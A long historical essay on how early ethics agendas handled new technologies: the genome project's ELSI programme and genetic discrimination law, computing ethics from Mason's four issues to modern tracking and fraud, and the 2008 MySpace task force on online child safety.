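Francis Collins, who succeeded Watson in 1993, at first wanted the working group to do more. He argued that it should make policy, paid for two more staff, and enlarged it to include clinicians, genome scientists and members of the public. Andrews became its chair in 1995.

Early in 1996 Collins vetoed the group's plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics, the study of how genes influence traits such as intelligence and aggression. Andrews resigned in February, saying the genome centre had interfered with the group's budget and position statements. She also accused Collins of having "begun to stack" the group by adding a genome scientist as a voting member without the group's nomination or vote. Collins denied preventing the group from expressing opinions, but said its autonomy needed some limits because it was "not a free-standing commission". The sociologist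 Troy Duster, who took over temporarily, urged the NIH to make the group independent and asked why the social consequences should get 5% of the money instead of half.

On April 30, Collins and his counterpart at the Department of Energy appointed a committee to review the arrangement. Its findings appeared that December as the *Report on the Joint NIH/DOE Committee*, from the genome centre later named the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). The committee concluded that the working group's responsibilities were too broad for any one body. It recorded serious concerns that the group lacked resources and independence and that staff did not share essential information with it, but chose not to settle the dispute over the information. It also conceded that a totally independent critique of federal research might be impossible from inside the government, a difficulty shared by independent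 evaluators inside AI companies.

The committee proposed splitting the work. A smaller group would oversee the grants, the NIH would coordinate research ethics across its institutes, and a new committee under the Secretary of Health and Human Services would handle policy. The remaining members of the working group resigned, and the group had stopped operating by 1997.

Joy Boyer and Jean McEwen, who directed the programme from the 1990s, describe the review in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)* as part of routine five-year planning. Dolan and colleagues also consider the possibility that Collins used it to get rid of a group whose agenda had diverged from the NIH's. The timing, two months after Andrews resigned, makes "routine" hard to accept. Still, the reviewers had a good argument. A group attached to a DNA-sequencing agency had little power over insurance or employment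 law, and the Secretary did set up a policy committee in 1998. The genome institute kept advisers who reviewed grants and suggested research priorities. Scholars could still publish what they liked, but they no longer had a standing group inside the project that could issue policy positions.

This was the second time behavioural genetics had caused trouble, although the 1990 list had mentioned its misuse. In 1992 the NIH withdrew funding for a conference on genetics and crime that its own reviewers had approved. That time the pressure came from members of the public who feared the meeting would encourage racism, and the NIH later restored the grant. A funder's worry about public opinion can evidently narrow an agenda as much as its loyalty to the science.

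### Genetic discrimination, from priority to law

Discrimination received the most sustained attention of any concern on the list. In 1991 the working group asked the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces laws against discrimination at work, whether the new disability law would stop employers from screening applicants' genes. The commission at first thought it would not, but changed its position in 1995 after years of negotiation. A task force on insurance recommended that insurers not refuse health coverage because of a person's past, present or future health. Its proposals went into President Clinton's 1993 health bill, which failed.

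A 1996 law stopped group health insurers from treating a genetic risk as a pre-existing condition. Members of Congress began proposing a broader law in 1995 and introduced more than two dozen bills before Congress passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) in May 2008. GINA forbids employers and health insurers to discriminate on the basis of genetic information, including relatives' test results and family medical history, and restricts their right to request this information. It does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance.

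Congress had little evidence that such discrimination was common. In *Preempting Discrimination*, Roberts (2010) found that supporters and opponents of GINA agreed on this, and called the law the first preemptive antidiscrimination law in America. In one survey, genetics professionals and primary care doctors knew of 582 people who had lost out on jobs or insurance because of a genetic predisposition. The researchers thought the number modest given how many patients these professionals saw. A doctor's report is also weak evidence of an employer's reasons. There were a few solid cases. In 1998 an appeals court allowed employees to sue the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory for testing Black workers for the sickle cell trait without their knowledge. The laboratory belonged to the Department of Energy, one of the genome project's two sponsors. In 2001 the EEOC sued the railway company BNSF for secretly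 running genetic tests on workers who had reported wrist injuries.

Fear of discrimination was much better documented. When Mark Hall and Stephen Rich surveyed genetic counsellors in 2000, 67% said that patients deciding whether to take a test for a late-onset condition were highly concerned about discrimination. Frightened people are also less likely to join studies or buy tests. One stated aim of GINA is to "allay their concerns" so that people would make use of genetic testing and research. Juengst had openly acknowledged this motive years earlier, when he compared protecting people from the misuse of genetic information to clearing any other bottleneck in the project. The concern that did best under this funding was thus one that threatened the science as well as the public. That does not make it a bad choice, but a self-interested funder would be expected to choose the same way.

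Few lawsuits have been brought under GINA. In January 2020, Bloomberg Law's *Genetic Bias Law Has Worked Perfectly, or Maybe Not at All* reported that, according to legal scholars, nobody had yet won a lawsuit over an employer's use of genetic information to discriminate. The EEOC had filed only 12 suits under the law, none since 2017.

The 2020 count can be correct even though two employees won a famous verdict under GINA in *Lowe v. Atlas Logistics Group Retail Services*. Their employer, a grocery warehouse company near Atlanta, had asked employees for cheek swabs to find out who had been defecating in its building. In May 2015 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia ruled that the company had broken the law. A jury then awarded the two men $2.23 million, of which $1.75 million was punitive, according to the law firm Mintz's *Jury Hits Employer With $2.2 Million Verdict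 For GINA Violations* (2015). A federal cap of $300,000 per plaintiff meant they could collect at most $600,000. The company was liable because it had asked for their DNA. The tests had pointed to neither man, and neither suffered any penalty at work, as another law firm, Barnes & Thornburg, explained.

Later cases have mostly followed the same pattern. In 2023 Dollar General agreed to pay $1 million to settle a 2017 EEOC suit that was partly about medical examiners asking applicants at an Alabama warehouse about their relatives' illnesses. Illinois has a stricter law that lets people claim $2,500 for a negligent violation and $15,000 for a reckless or intentional one without proving injury. Since 2023 workers have filed dozens of suits there, mainly over questions about family history in pre-employment medical exams.

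A count of court victories misses disputes that people settled or never took to court. *Genetic Data and Civil Rights* (2016) recounts the case of Pamela Fink of Connecticut, whose employer dismissed her in 2010, a few months after a genetic test showed a high risk of breast cancer and she had both breasts removed. By her account, she had been an exemplary employee until then. Roberts foresaw that if discrimination never became widespread, nobody would be able to tell whether GINA had worked or had never been needed. Life insurance offers a partial comparison. In Australia, where life insurers could use genetic test results, researchers documented people who had trouble getting cover because of their results, and the government announced a ban in 2024. The fear was therefore reasonable for insurers at least, but it remains unclear whether it was for employers.

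### Later harms from genetic data

The best-known harms since then have come from outside the clinic. In 2023 attackers got into about 14,000 accounts at 23andMe, which sells DNA tests directly to consumers, by trying passwords stolen from other websites. They then used a feature that matches customers with their genetic relatives to collect information about 6.9 million people, most of whose own accounts had not been broken into. The attackers advertised lists of customers with Ashkenazi Jewish and Chinese ancestry.

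Privacy had been a priority in 1991, but the researchers who studied it were thinking of medical records, stored tissue and the army's collection of soldiers' DNA. Boyer and McEwen write that the ancestry-testing industry was "scarcely envisioned in the 1990s". Still, with money from the Department of Energy, Annas and two colleagues drafted a model privacy law that would have been useful. It would have made DNA samples the property of the people they came from, who could have had them destroyed. Maryland legislators considered a version in 1995, but Congress never enacted it.

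Ownership became urgent in March 2025, when 23andMe filed for bankruptcy and the data of some 15 million customers went up for sale. More than two dozen states sued to prevent a sale without each customer's consent. A nonprofit led by the company's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, bought the business for $305 million and promised to keep its privacy policies. GINA does not regulate who may own a genetic database, and state law had offered little protection. In 2023 a federal appeals court dismissed an Illinois suit over the investment firm Blackstone's purchase of Ancestry, another testing company, because an ordinary takeover did not amount to a forced disclosure of customers' data. The 1990 list had included ownership and control of genetic information, and property rights under commercialisation, but neither became a priority.

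Criminal justice was on the list too, and by 1992 other official bodies had studied the use of DNA as evidence. They had in mind comparing a suspect's DNA with a sample. Police now also search genealogy databases for a suspect's relatives, as they did in 2018 to identify the Golden State Killer, who later admitted 13 murders. In 2014, police investigating a 1996 murder in Idaho Falls found a partial match with a man who had given DNA to a genealogy project. This led them to his son, the film-maker Michael Usry, who was under suspicion for about a month before a test cleared him. In 2019 a better search found the killer and exonerated Christopher Tapp, who had spent some 20 years in prison for the crime. Boyer and McEwen still leave open whether the programme should cover forensic uses of DNA.

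The 1990 list did not mention whose DNA researchers would study. By 2018, about 78% of the participants in studies linking genetic variants to disease were of European descent, and risk scores based on such studies are much less accurate for people of African descent. This imbalance has already harmed some patients. In 2016, Arjun Manrai and colleagues reported that several patients of African or unspecified ancestry had tested positive for an inherited heart condition because of harmless variants. Including more Black Americans in the comparison data would probably have prevented the errors.

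The ELSI programme's caution may even have worked against it. In the early 1990s, population geneticists proposed collecting DNA from 500 isolated indigenous peoples. A historian with ELSI funding correctly predicted that the plan would anger people in poorer countries, and the NIH and the Department of Energy declined to support it. Juengst counted this as a success. The plan was to study human migration and evolution, so it would probably not have done much for medicine, but it was one of the few proposals at the time to sample widely outside Europe.

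### The case for the programme

The programme's defenders reply that its list of topics is a poor guide to what it did, because grant holders could change topics. Their best example is research on families with inherited diseases. The 1990 list did not include whether scientists should recruit a patient's relatives through the patient, or whether they may publish a family tree that neighbours would recognise. Scientists and patients' groups raised these questions at an ELSI conference in February 1991, and by 1993 the NIH had written guidance on them for every ethics review board in the country.

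Boyer and McEwen give other examples. The programme paid for seven studies of screening for carriers of cystic fibrosis, which informed the guidelines that American obstetricians and geneticists adopted. When it emerged in 1995 that most of the DNA for the first human reference sequence would come from one person, ELSI staff and scholars objected, and the project recruited more donors with proper consent. Early grants also funded work on altering human embryos, a subject that the Asilomar organisers had excluded and that many people then considered fanciful. Scholars now use that work in debates about gene editing.

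The funding did not stop researchers from criticising the project either. Juengst names several grant holders who went on to question the project's assumptions and publicity, and quotes a geneticist who called it the only federal science programme "that feeds the dogs that bite it". Juengst, Boyer and McEwen all ran the programme and have reason to think well of it, but anyone can check that the guidance and guidelines exist. Their case is weaker on the topics that nobody applied to study. A review in 2000 found few legal, philosophical or economic analyses among the grants, and Dolan and colleagues suspect that work of no use to medicine had trouble competing for funds.

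A topic neglected early on can still receive attention later, as patents did. Congress had named patents in its 1993 law, but the programme gave them little systematic attention until it began funding larger research centres in 2004. Findings from this research went into a federal advisory report, which became part of the evidence in the case against the testing company Myriad Genetics. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled in that case that nobody can patent naturally occurring DNA.

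The table grades the agenda of 1990–91, taking the nine topics and the four priorities together.

| Concern | Attention in 1990–91 | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination by employers and health insurers | Prioritised | GINA in 2008, few proven cases before or since |
| Theft of genetic data | Prioritised as medical privacy, with consumer companies absent | 6.9 million people affected by the 23andMe breach |
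| Sale of genetic databases | Listed, under ownership and commercialisation | Data of about 15 million people changed hands in a bankruptcy |
| Police use of genealogy databases | Listed, under criminal justice | Murders solved and a prisoner exonerated, some innocent people investigated |
| Gene patents | Listed | Supreme Court ruling against patents on natural DNA in 2013 |
| Confidentiality in family studies | Absent in 1990, taken up from 1991 | Federal guidance by 1993 |
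| Data mostly from people of European ancestry | Absent | Less accurate risk scores and some wrong test results for other groups |
| Whether the project deserved its money | Excluded | Left to Congress and outside critics |

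## The internet and the concerns carried over from earlier computing

By the time the public discovered the internet in the early 1990s, professors and professional societies already had a list of ethical concerns, which they had drawn up for databases, office systems and campus networks. Much of what they listed turned out to matter. But they sorted the new network's problems into their existing categories, and problems that fitted none of them got little attention.

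In their mid-1990s paper *Ethical and social issues of the Internet*, Platt and Morrison openly carried over four issues that Richard Mason, a professor of management information systems, had proposed in 1986. They acknowledged that Mason had not specifically mentioned the internet, but thought his framework would bring "some logic" to a "wild-west, frontier justice situation".

### Mason's four issues

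Mason, in *Four Ethical Issues of the Information Age*, wrote for other specialists in business computing and drew his examples from government and business.

| Issue | Mason's question | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | What must people reveal about themselves, and to whom? | Government agencies matching their files |
| Accuracy | Who answers for errors in information? | A bank that foreclosed on a couple who had paid |
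| Property | Who owns information and the channels that carry it? | Software built from experts' knowledge |
| Accessibility | What information does a person have a right to obtain? | Databases that cost thousands of dollars to use |

On privacy, he argued that facts reveal more when combined. A person may let one institution collect fact A and another collect fact B without wanting anyone to hold both. American agencies were already combining their files. Federal officials had compared employment records with overdue student loans and found 46,860 employees and retirees whose pay they might seize. Massachusetts had sent welfare recipients' Social Security numbers to 117 banks to look for people with more savings than the rules allowed.

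Mason illustrated the issue of accuracy with the story of Louis Marches, an immigrant in Los Angeles who walked to his bank every month and had a teller stamp his payment book. One September the bank's computer showed a missed payment. The staff trusted the computer record over his stamped book, refused his later payments and foreclosed. His wife, who was recovering from a heart attack, had a near-fatal stroke when she heard. The bank eventually paid the couple $268,000.

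Mason's warning proved to be one of the most accurate early warnings about computers, and Britain's Post Office later made the same mistake on a far larger scale. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in its branches, largely on the evidence of accounting software called Horizon that could show shortfalls when no money was missing. A public inquiry reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result.

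His section on property has a more mixed record. He asked how the makers of expert systems, an early form of artificial intelligence, would compensate the doctors and geologists whose knowledge they had copied, and the same question now arises about AI trained on people's writing. He also worried that growing traffic would jam the airwaves, but engineers and regulators have since found room for far more of it.

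### Five offences and six tracks

Mason did not make crime or security a separate issue. Both became part of the agenda after November 1988, when Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the internet and disabled thousands of computers. Two months later, the Internet Activities Board, the committee that oversaw the network's technical development, published a memo called *Ethics and the Internet* (1989). The memo mentions only "recent events", but these clearly include the Morris worm.

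The board named five kinds of unethical conduct: seeking unauthorised access, disrupting the network's intended use, wasting people's time or computing capacity, destroying the integrity of data, and compromising users' privacy. It described access as a privilege, because the government paid for much of the network, and held users responsible for the network's health. The board promised to look for technical safeguards, but warned that security could be expensive and might restrict the free flow of information.

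All five offences are ways a user might misuse a research facility, which was a fair description of the internet in 1989. The National Science Foundation, whose network carried much of the traffic, restricted commercial use, so a business funded by advertising could hardly have existed there.

The National Conference on Computing and Values, held in New Haven in August 1991, was a more deliberate attempt to set an agenda. The National Science Foundation paid part of the cost, and the planners asked small working groups to recommend research for the next five years. Bynum (1991), in *Computing and Values*, the first announcement, listed six tracks:

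- privacy and confidentiality
- security and crime
- ownership of software and intellectual property
- equity and access to computing
- the teaching of computing and values
- policy issues in campus computing

The planners hoped for about 85 people from each of six groups: computer professionals, philosophers, social scientists, policymakers, business leaders and administrators of academic computing. Ordinary customers were not among them. By May the organisers were advertising about 400 places instead of 500 (Maner, 1991, *2ND CALL, COMPUTING & VALUES CONFERENCE, AUG 12-16*). The choice of groups helps to explain the conference's tracks. Privacy, property and access were three of Mason's four issues, and campus administrators had a track on the problems of their own jobs.

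### A computer with an owner

In most of these texts, a computer has an identifiable owner, such as a bank, an agency or a university, and identifiable users with accounts, files or payment records there. The ethical question is then how the owner should treat the users, or how the users should behave.

*Computing & Privacy*, the proceedings of the privacy track at the National Conference on Computing and Values, includes a report from a working group that discussed whether a university may search students' files for four-letter words, and what a system manager should do on finding password-stealing tools in someone's account. The group wanted the National Science Foundation to withhold network grants from institutions that had no privacy policy. This would have been a practical remedy on a campus, but it offers little to someone whose data goes to dozens of unfamiliar companies when they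 open a web page.

The group even discussed pornography in these terms, asking whether the university had any more right to look for it in a student's files than in a dormitory room.

Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation showed more foresight in the track's main address, arguing that Americans should now watch private companies as closely as the government. He had chaired the federal committee whose 1973 report became the basis of the Privacy Act, which covers the government's own files. He recalled that people in the 1970s had regarded the government as the main threat to privacy, but since then an industry had grown up that bought and sold personal data.

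Ware's best example was Lotus MarketPlace: Households, a planned compact disc with the names, addresses, estimated incomes and buying habits of 120 million people. Lotus had cancelled it in January 1991 after a protest that spread largely by email. He also asked who should be allowed to see supermarket checkout records. He went through nine possible remedies, from a federal data protection board to paying people royalties for their data, and found none wholly satisfactory.

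The other tracks also contained warnings. In *Computer Security*, from the National Conference on Computing and Values, Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI International named "remotely perpetrated fraud" and "detailed tracking of individual activities" among the new things computers made possible. He also found a flaw in the usual definition of computer crime. The Morris worm had exploited four weaknesses, none of which required explicit authorisation, so calling its actions "unauthorised" did not describe what had gone wrong.

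### What people outside the profession predicted

Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database* holds more than 4,200 statements that 1,000 people made between 1990 and 1995 about the future of networked communications. Janna Anderson, a professor at Elon, compiled it in 2003 with the help of 65 undergraduates.

The team spent a month identifying 200 "Internet personalities", then eight months searching for their names in books, newspapers, magazines and online. According to Elon University, the researchers also recorded predictions by anyone else they came across, and drew on nearly 500 publications. Bill Gates and Nicholas Negroponte, who both wrote books of predictions, are over-represented. The database can therefore show that somebody voiced a concern, but it is a poor guide to how many people shared it.

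Elon University's *Understanding Search Fields in the Early ’90s Predictions Database* lists eight topics: communication, community and culture, controversial issues, economic structures, getting information, global relationships and politics, information infrastructure, and general remarks. The "controversial issues" include privacy, crime and fraud, pornography, copyright, censorship and the digital divide. "Social withdrawal/addiction" is a subtopic of community and culture. Advertising is listed under getting information, separately from privacy, and no subtopic is devoted to monopoly. The researchers settled on these headings after collecting the predictions, so the headings reflect what seemed important in 2003 as well as in 1995.

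The predictions were often hopeful. Nearly 200 concern education, and Elon University describes these as enthusiastic, with some warnings that schools would use the new tool in old ways. But a search for "surveillance" also brings up dozens of results. In 1994 Fred Weingarten, the director of an association of computing researchers, told *BusinessWeek* that many people expected privacy to be "the nightmare issue" of the new information highway, according to an entry in the Elon University database.

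Some warnings were more specific than anything in Mason's article or the 1989 memo. Justin Hall, a student who kept one of the first online diaries, wrote in 1995 that people would get "more personalized mail from products than from people". Advertisers, he added, "will know us, and they will manipulate us". The writer Howard Rheingold warned in *Newsweek* in 1993 that charlatans would get to know people online in order to swindle them. Eric Schmidt, then at Sun Microsystems and later the head of Google, pointed out that a criminal with a network could attack a million people at a time.

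Far fewer people seem to have expected a handful of companies to dominate the network. The education writer Lewis Perelman thought knowledge would move "horizontally, among many people" and undermine every bureaucracy. Evan Schwartz did ask in *Wired* in 1994 whether "moguls like Malone" would control electronic democracy, but John Malone ran a cable television company, so Schwartz too was thinking of a danger from an older technology.

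### The pornography panic of 1995

Congress turned first to children's access to indecent material online, which the profession had barely discussed. On June 14, 1995, the Senate voted 84 to 16 for a measure by Senator James Exon of Nebraska to prevent that access. Within two weeks, *Time* published a cover story on "cyberporn", based on a study in the *Georgetown Law Journal* by Marty Rimm, an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University.

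Rimm had surveyed 917,410 pictures, descriptions, stories and film clips. He reported that 83.5% of the images in certain newsgroups (public discussion boards) were pornographic. Senator Charles Grassley then told the Senate that 83.5% of all computerised photographs on the internet were pornographic, a much broader claim than Rimm's.

Within days, Donna Hoffman and Thomas Novak of Vanderbilt University identified serious flaws in the study. Most of the 917,410 items were not on the internet but came from private adult bulletin boards that customers dialled directly and paid to use. The 83.5% figure covered only newsgroups where people posted images. *Time* itself had reported that pornographic images accounted for about 3% of newsgroup messages and that newsgroups made up 11.5% of internet traffic. Multiplying the two gives roughly a third of 1%. No expert had reviewed the study before publication,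 since students edit the journal.

Rimm cannot have caused the Senate's vote, which came first, but he gave the bill's supporters a memorable number. President Clinton signed the Communications Decency Act in February 1996. The act set a penalty of up to two years in prison for knowingly making "indecent" or "patently offensive" material available online to people under 18. A federal court in Philadelphia blocked these provisions that June. The Supreme Court struck them down in June 1997, in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*, because they would have suppressed much speech that adults have a right to send and receive.

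Section 230, the part of the Act that survived, has mattered more. It generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden wrote it partly so that companies could remove offensive material without becoming liable for whatever they left up. Companies have since used it as a defence in lawsuits over fraud, harassment and harm to teenagers. Congress had largely decided who would be liable for such harms during a dispute about pornography, before it had considered them.

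The 1995 panic rested on a mistake about how much of the internet was pornographic, but the concern was not baseless. Children did find pornography online, and about half the American states now require adult sites to check visitors' ages. The Supreme Court upheld the Texas version of these laws in June 2025.

### Crimes that the victim authorises

Computer crime received plenty of official attention. McEwen's *Research Needs for Computer Crime* describes an online conference in 1995 at which 86 investigators, prosecutors, academics and others advised the US Justice Department's research arm, the National Institute of Justice, on what to study. They were right to take the subject seriously, given the number of people affected and the money lost. The FBI's complaint centre for internet crime received 288,000 reports in 2015 and more than a million in 2025, according to ASIS International's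 *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams*.

However, the typical crime differs from the one the 1989 memo put first. According to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, victims reported losing nearly $21 billion that year, of which more than $17.7 billion, or about 85%, went to fraud. The average loss was roughly $39,000 for each of some 453,000 fraud complaints. Fake investments were the largest source of these losses. In many such schemes, the victim meets a stranger online, comes to trust them and sends the money willingly, without anyone breaking into a computer. Access controls do little to stop a payment that the account holder has authorised.

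Ransomware, in which attackers lock up an organisation's data and demand payment, is much closer to what computer scientists feared around 1990. The FBI recorded just over 3,600 complaints and $32.3 million in losses in 2025, but Security Point Break (2026) reports the bureau's own caution that many victims leave out the cost of downtime and repairs. A single attack in 2024, on the American medical payments company Change Healthcare, exposed the data of about 190 million people and cost its owner about $3 billion that year, more than 90 times the FBI's total for all ransomware in 2025. In 2025 a London hospital trust confirmed that an attack on its blood-testing provider the year before had contributed to a patient's death.

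### Privacy, advertising and concentration

Every professional list from 1986 to 1991 included privacy, so the early agendas did anticipate this concern. But who collects the data, and why, has changed. Mason mostly feared that officials would combine records that citizens had been required to provide. Today, advertising companies collect much of the data as a by-product of free services.

In *Exposed*, Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025) matched the sites that about 1,130 American adults visited over the month of June 2022 with the results of a tool that scans pages for tracking software. More than 99% of the people encountered an advertising tracker or a third-party cookie, a small file that lets an outside company recognise the same browser on different sites. Half of them did so within the first 12 hours. The typical person visited sites carrying trackers from 242 organisations.

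The tracking was also concentrated. For the median person, a single organisation, usually Google, could observe 54% of all visits. Shen and colleagues measured what companies could see, which may be more than they recorded. But the scans covered only about three-quarters of the visits and missed tracking inside mobile apps, so the real exposure could be higher.

This is Mason's argument about facts A and B on a scale he did not imagine, and it results partly from progress on another of his four issues, access. In 1986 he complained that information once free in libraries was moving into databases that only the well-off could afford. Advertising reversed this by funding search engines, news and maps that anyone online can use, although the International Telecommunication Union estimates that about 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025. This advertising relies partly on tracking users,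 and Shen and colleagues cite research in which blocking cookies cut publishers' revenue by more than half. Listing the four issues separately makes it easy to miss that improving access could reduce people's privacy.

The earlier ethics agenda most clearly missed the concentration of control. Mason asked who owned the channels of communication, but he was thinking of the shortage of radio frequencies. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search, and in April 2025 another judge ruled against it over parts of its advertising technology. Google disputes both rulings. If the rulings are right, advertisers and publishers have lost money because of the lack of competition, and users have had fewer alternatives to a company that can track them across much of the web.

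### Later additions to Mason's list

Scholars have returned to Mason's list several times. In 2006 Alan Peslak published a survey in which people still considered all four issues important. This supports the items on the list, but the survey covered only those four, so it could not show whether others were missing. In 2010 James Parrish adapted the framework to social networking sites, with principles for sharing information. This added something new, because Mason had written about institutions that hold data on people, whereas users of these sites also expose their friends. Parrish's principles still largely did not address the design of the sites.

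In 2020, Jacob Young, Tyler Smith and Shawn Zheng added three issues for the age of big data: behavioural surveillance, interpretation and governance. Surveillance covers the continuous observation that advertising depends on. Interpretation addresses a gap in Mason's idea of accuracy, since a company can draw a false or unfair conclusion about someone from correct records. Governance concerns who oversees the use of the data. These additions are improvements, but they came after years of public argument about online tracking, and they still focus on information. When a pensioner sends her savings to a fake investment adviser, or a publisher has nowhere else to sell its advertising space, the harm is only loosely about data. Disinformation also fits awkwardly, because Mason's idea of accuracy was about false records of a person rather than false stories that reach millions.

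The table grades the agenda of 1986–96, taking Mason's article, the memo, the conference and the actions of Congress together.

| Concern | Attention in 1986–96 | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in computer records | Listed | More than 900 convictions in the Post Office case alone |
| Break-ins and malicious software | Prioritised | About 190 million people affected by one attack in 2024, at least one death linked to another |
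| Fraud against individuals online | Listed | $17.7 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2025 |
| Commercial use of personal data | Prioritised as the sale of records, with advertising-funded services absent | Trackers encountered by more than 99% of an American sample within a month |
| Unequal access | Prioritised | Much information free to anyone online, about 2.2 billion people offline |
| Pornography | Listed in 1991 as a question about campus files, prioritised by Congress from 1995 | Main provisions struck down in 1997, age checks now required in about half the states |
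| Control by a few companies | Absent | Two US rulings that Google held illegal monopolies |

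## Social media and the search for online predators

Congress tried in 1995 to keep children away from pornography online. About a decade later, state attorneys general focused on the strangers children might meet on social networking sites. New York investigators who posed on Facebook as 12- to 14-year-olds quickly heard from users looking for sex, according to WRAL's *MySpace Agrees to New Safety Measures*, and officials investigating the sites said lawsuits were possible. MySpace negotiated with the attorneys general for nearly two years before signing the January 2008 agreement.

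Online predators were a politically convenient issue for the attorneys general, most of whom have to win elections. The victims were children, prosecutors could convict the culprits, and the officials believed that making sites verify their users' ages would fix the problem. These criteria made officials less likely to take up dangers without an obvious culprit, however many children they affected. Adam Thierer, who sat on the task force that the agreement created, blamed television for much of the demand for action. In *Internet Safety Technical Task Force Releases Final Report* (Technology Liberation Front, 2009), he singled out NBC's "To Catch a Predator", a series that filmed men arriving to meet someone they thought was a child.

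### How the agreement framed the problem

According to the agreement, social networking sites "can be misused as a means to commit crimes against minors". On this view, harm occurs when a user breaks the rules or a child sees something unsuitable. This hardly covers harm from a site that works exactly as its designers intended.

MySpace had to organise the Internet Safety Technical Task Force "with a focus on finding and developing online identity authentication tools". The group's directors asked in the *Task Force Project Plan* (2008) whether technology could limit harmful contact, limit children's access to inappropriate content, and give parents more control. They also had to assess age verification specifically.

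Members joined at MySpace's invitation. They included social networks that would have had to pay for age checks, and Aristotle, IDology and Sentinel, which sold identity checks. Harvard's Berkman Center ran the project and drafted the reports, with help from a panel of academics and a panel of technologists who had no financial stake. Facebook signed its own *Joint Statement on Key Principles of Social Networking Sites Safety* with the attorneys general that May, with the same emphasis on checking identity.

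### What the task force found

The directors had the academics review the research first because they felt they could not judge any technology without knowing which dangers children actually faced. The Internet Safety Technical Task Force's final report of December 31, 2008 ranked bullying as the most frequent threat and concluded that a child's psychological state and family predicted risk better than the sites the child used. In a passage that TIME reprinted, the report recommended making online harassment "the top priority".

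That ranking has held up fairly well. In surveys by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in both 2011 and 2021, about 16% of high school students reported being bullied electronically in the previous year.

According to the report, other minors and young adults accounted for 90–94% of online sexual solicitations in which the child knew the person's approximate age. In 69% of solicitations, the person did not attempt offline contact. The first figure is only partly reassuring, because a 22-year-old who propositions a 13-year-old counts as a young adult.

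The technologists reviewed 40 products, and the task force endorsed none. Age checks relied on public records, which cover adults much better than children. Such checks work fairly well for online wine sales, because customers want to prove who they are and the courier can check again at the door, but an adult looking for children to exploit has no reason to prove he is one. Germany and South Korea had national systems, but these depended on identity numbers issued at birth, which Americans have long resisted.

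Some members also thought the checks themselves would be dangerous. In the Internet Safety Technical Task Force's *Statements from Members of the Task Force* (2008), the child-safety group iKeepSafe asked what would happen when someone hacked a database of children's details. In October 2025 the chat service Discord announced that attackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a contractor, many submitted to settle disputes about age.

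### The attorneys general object

Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, who had led the negotiations with Roy Cooper of North Carolina, said the report downplayed predators by relying on "outdated or inadequate" research. He also said it had identified 40 technologies that could make sites safer immediately (Connecticut Attorney General's Office, *CT Attorney General Calls Social Networking Report "Step Forward"*, 2009). This overstated the review, which recommended none of them. Henry McMaster of South Carolina withdrew his state from the working group, citing 147 arrests and 66 convictions since 2004 (South Carolina Attorney General's Office, *McMaster Rips Faulty Internet Predator Report*, 2009). Those arrests prove that some men were looking for children online, but the state found them by sending officers undercover, so the total depends on police effort as well as on the number of offenders.

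In February 2009 Blumenthal announced that MySpace had found about 90,000 registered sex offenders among its users, and said this "powerfully refutes" the task force (Connecticut Attorney General's Office's *CT, NC Attorneys General Say MySpace Response To Subpoena Reveals 90,000 Registered* (2009)). The figure does not refute the task force, because having a profile is not evidence of approaching a child, and fewer than one in a thousand of MySpace's more than 100 million users were known offenders. The figure misses offenders who used false names, though, as Blumenthal pointed out.

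The companies that sold age checks had a better argument, though they stood to profit from it. IDology objected that a small percentage of a huge population is still a lot of people. MySpace claimed 8.5 million American users under 18, so a danger that reached only 1% of them would affect 85,000 children. Aristotle complained that the task force had never asked for MySpace's data on how sex offenders used the site, and that MySpace was destroying it. The task force's directors admitted that nobody had studied this. The chairman, John Palfrey, told eSchool News that they had no funding for new research, and many of the studies they relied on had used data from before 2006, when social networking took off.

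### What the framing left out

The two sides argued about which users endangered children. Neither asked how the sites held children's attention or made money. The agreement mentions advertising only to keep tobacco and alcohol adverts from young users and to promise talks with Google about other unsuitable adverts. Some of the features people now blame did not yet exist.

| Feature | When it appeared |
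|---|---|
| Advertising as the main source of income | Google promised MySpace's owner at least $900 million in August 2006, Facebook opened its own advertising system in November 2007 |
| Facebook's News Feed, a selection of friends' activity | September 2006 |
| Facebook's "like" button | February 2009 |
| Popular posts first by default on Facebook | October 2009 |
| YouTube recommendations tuned to increase viewing time | 2012 |
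| Mass use of Facebook in Myanmar | From about 2014 |
| Ranked feeds on Twitter and Instagram | 2016 |

Advertising was the easiest of these to see. In November 2007 Facebook introduced Beacon, which told people's friends what they had bought on other websites. More than 50,000 users signed a protest, and in December, weeks before MySpace signed its agreement, Facebook let people turn Beacon off. That month the Federal Trade Commission also proposed principles for advertising based on tracking. The attorneys general may have thought the subject was the commission's responsibility, much as the biologists at Asilomar had left weapons to a treaty.

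Compulsive use also drew a warning in March 2008, the month of the task force's first meeting, when the psychiatrist Jerald Block argued in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* that internet addiction should be an official diagnosis. He was writing about gaming, pornography and messaging, and most of his evidence came from South Korea and China. The task force's members tended to see social networks as good for troubled teenagers. ConnectSafely, a safety group, noted that MySpace referred many users to a suicide helpline, and Bebo described a section of its site where mental health charities could reach these teenagers. Both points were true, but they made it harder to imagine the sites themselves as a cause of distress.

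### Myanmar and political manipulation

The deadliest events linked to Facebook took place in Myanmar, where almost nobody used it in 2008. Mobile internet became cheap there from 2014, and for most users Facebook was effectively the internet. In August 2017 the army began a campaign against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. In 2018 the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar called an estimate of 10,000 deaths conservative. It described Facebook as "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and the company's response as slow and ineffective.

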